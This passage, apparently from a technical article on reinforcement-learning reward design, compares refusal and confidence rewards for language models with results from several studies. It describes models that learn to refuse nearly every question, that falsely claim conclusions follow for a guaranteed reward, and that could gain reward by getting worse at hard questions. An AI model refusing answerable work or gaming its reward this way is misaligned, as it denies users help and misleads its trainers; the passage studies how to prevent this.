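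Changing the reward itself to give 0.5 for refusing would raise the average reward in the group with one correct answer and lower that answer's advantage from +1.89 to +1.26. Adjusting the advantage afterwards leaves it at +1.89. When Pan and colleagues tried changing the reward, average accuracy fell from 67.1% with the fixed reward to 66.3%.

The evidence that adjusting the reward improves refusals is weak. It comes from tests of Llama-3.1-8B on 31 datasets, using a measure that combines the share of unanswerable questions the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are justified. The adjusted reward beat the fixed one on 17 datasets, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 36% of the time. Each result comes from one training run. An adjustment 0.3 times the usual size did worse than both the full adjustment and no adjustment, which is hard to explain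 except by chance or instability.

The method could also make the abstention trap worse. In a group of four wrong answers and four refusals, p̂ is 0, so the advantage of each refusal doubles from +1 to +2. The runs lasted about 20 updates and used questions that came with documents, so they don't show what would happen over longer training on harder questions.

Gao and colleagues use a different adaptive reward. If at least one response in the group is correct, correct answers earn +1 and both wrong answers and refusals earn −1. If none is correct, refusals earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1.

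This makes refusing less attractive, but it also brings back some of the incentive to guess. If the other seven responses in a group of eight all give answers, a guess earns more on average than a refusal whenever its chance of being right is above about 20%, compared with 50% under the fixed reward. A single lucky guess makes a question count as answerable. On a four-option question, eight blind guesses include a right answer 90% of the time, so the reward would usually penalize refusing even if the model knew nothing.

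### Making attempts pay before tightening the reward

The model's average accuracy determines whether answering earns more reward than declining, and training can raise that accuracy. A developer can therefore let the model improve before rewarding refusals. Gao and colleagues train the model in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the binary reward and half use the adaptive reward. In the second, all questions use the adaptive reward. The table shows the results on NaturalQuestions.

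| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, binary | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed three levels | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, binary | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% | −26.0 |
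| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed three levels | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two stages | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

Two-stage training kept more correct answers than the fixed reward did in both models. For Qwen, it also kept nearly five times as many wrong answers and had a lower net score. Gao and colleagues rate the two-stage model higher because they use a reliability score from earlier work that is lower for models that refuse most questions. On each of three other test sets, both two-stage models had the better net score.

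The binary-reward results suggest why Llama gained more than Qwen. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, a model must get more than 50% of its answers right for answering to earn a positive reward on average. Llama got about 41% right before training and 56% after binary training, while Qwen reached only 37% after binary training.

The first stage can't use the binary reward alone. When it did, Llama stopped refusing altogether, so the second stage had no refusals to reinforce. When training used only the adaptive reward from the start, Llama refused half of the questions and got only 36.0% right.

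Bottman and Oblomkov describe the same problem as a race between improving and giving up. In their experiment with grade-school problems, answering and refusing initially earned the same reward at a penalty of 2.34, the threshold. With a slightly larger penalty of 2.93, the model reached the accuracy it needed within 40 updates, so it kept answering. With a penalty four times the threshold, it needed 90% accuracy. It reached only 77% in one run and 80% in another, and had stopped answering by update 80.

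The rise in accuracy was mostly real learning. In a run with a quarter of the threshold penalty, accuracy still rose from 71% to 79% even though the model hardly ever declined to answer, so the gain did not come simply from skipping hard problems. Responses without a readable answer also got the penalty, so this experiment gave the model no reward for running out of tokens.

One recommended approach is to start with a reward that makes answering worth more on average than declining, measure the model's accuracy again, and then raise the penalty for wrong answers only as far as the new accuracy allows. At 79% accuracy, for example, answering and declining earn the same average reward when the penalty is 0.79 / 0.21, or about 3.8, so a developer could start with a penalty of 1 and later raise it to 3.5.

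Bottman and Oblomkov tested this order on logic puzzles but not on refusals. In each puzzle, the model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. When it didn't follow, the model could either try to prove that, which earned a reward of 0.83 if a checker accepted the proof, or falsely claim that it did, which always earned 0.60. This guaranteed reward corresponds to the guaranteed 0 for refusing.

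The starting model's proofs were valid 66% of the time, so an attempt earned an average reward of 0.55, less than the false claim earned. In three runs that used these rewards from the start, the share of puzzles on which the model attempted a proof fell to between 4% and 15%, and after 160 updates it had recovered only to between 20% and 47%. The researchers then trained the starting model with a reward only for valid proofs, which raised its success rate to 77% and the average reward for an attempt, under the original rewards, to 0.64. In three runs that started from this newly trained model and used the original rewards, the model ended up attempting a proof on 78% to 82% of the puzzles.

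Under a token limit, training first with a lenient reward could teach the model to finish its responses. Chen and Li's model barely learned to do this with a penalty of 1 from the start. They used the same reward throughout each run, so their results don't show whether adding the penalty later would work better.

### Paying for accurate confidence

A developer can also have the model answer every question and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

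correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that the model writes after its answer. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of forecasts.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states 30%, it earns 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, for an average of 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09. If it states 90%, it earns 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, for an average of −0.27. The model earns the most on average by stating the true chance, and its average reward is then the square of that chance. That square is never below 0, so the model has no reason to stop answering, and it always gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

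The correctness term is essential because, with the squared term alone, an answer honestly given 30% confidence would earn −0.21 on average and one given 10% would earn −0.09, so the model could raise its reward by getting worse at hard questions. Che and colleagues recommend counting correctness more than once, for example twice. If it counts only once, an honest model's average reward is the square of its accuracy, which barely changes as a model that is almost never right improves. The extra weight makes the reward rise more with each improvement.

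Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. Replacing the binary reward lowered accuracy from 63.0% to 62.1% and reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 37 percentage points to 3. On six other datasets, the gap was still 21 points, down from 46, so the model's stated confidence is much less reliable on unfamiliar questions.

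Che and colleagues propose this kind of training to fix the collapse. The model always answers during training, and the developer withholds low-confidence answers only once the model is in use, as Chen and Li did with their filter. On the mixture of questions that had made the 1.5-billion-parameter model refuse everything, the share of answers above the confidence cutoff rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers used a small trained classifier to read confidence from the model's internal state, so these results don't show that the model could have stated its confidence accurately in writing.

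The confidence reward would also change the decision near a token limit, if cut-off responses earn 0 and the model leaves room to state its confidence. In the stopping example, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.10² = 0.01. Continuing, with a 10% chance of finishing and 80% accuracy, has an expected reward of 0.10 × 0.80² = 0.064. The confidence reward therefore favours continuing, while the binary reward favours guessing. Once the model has room only for an answer and a confidence, guessing still earns slightly more than running out of tokens. But the model earns the most by stating a confidence of 10%, and the developer can then withhold the answer.
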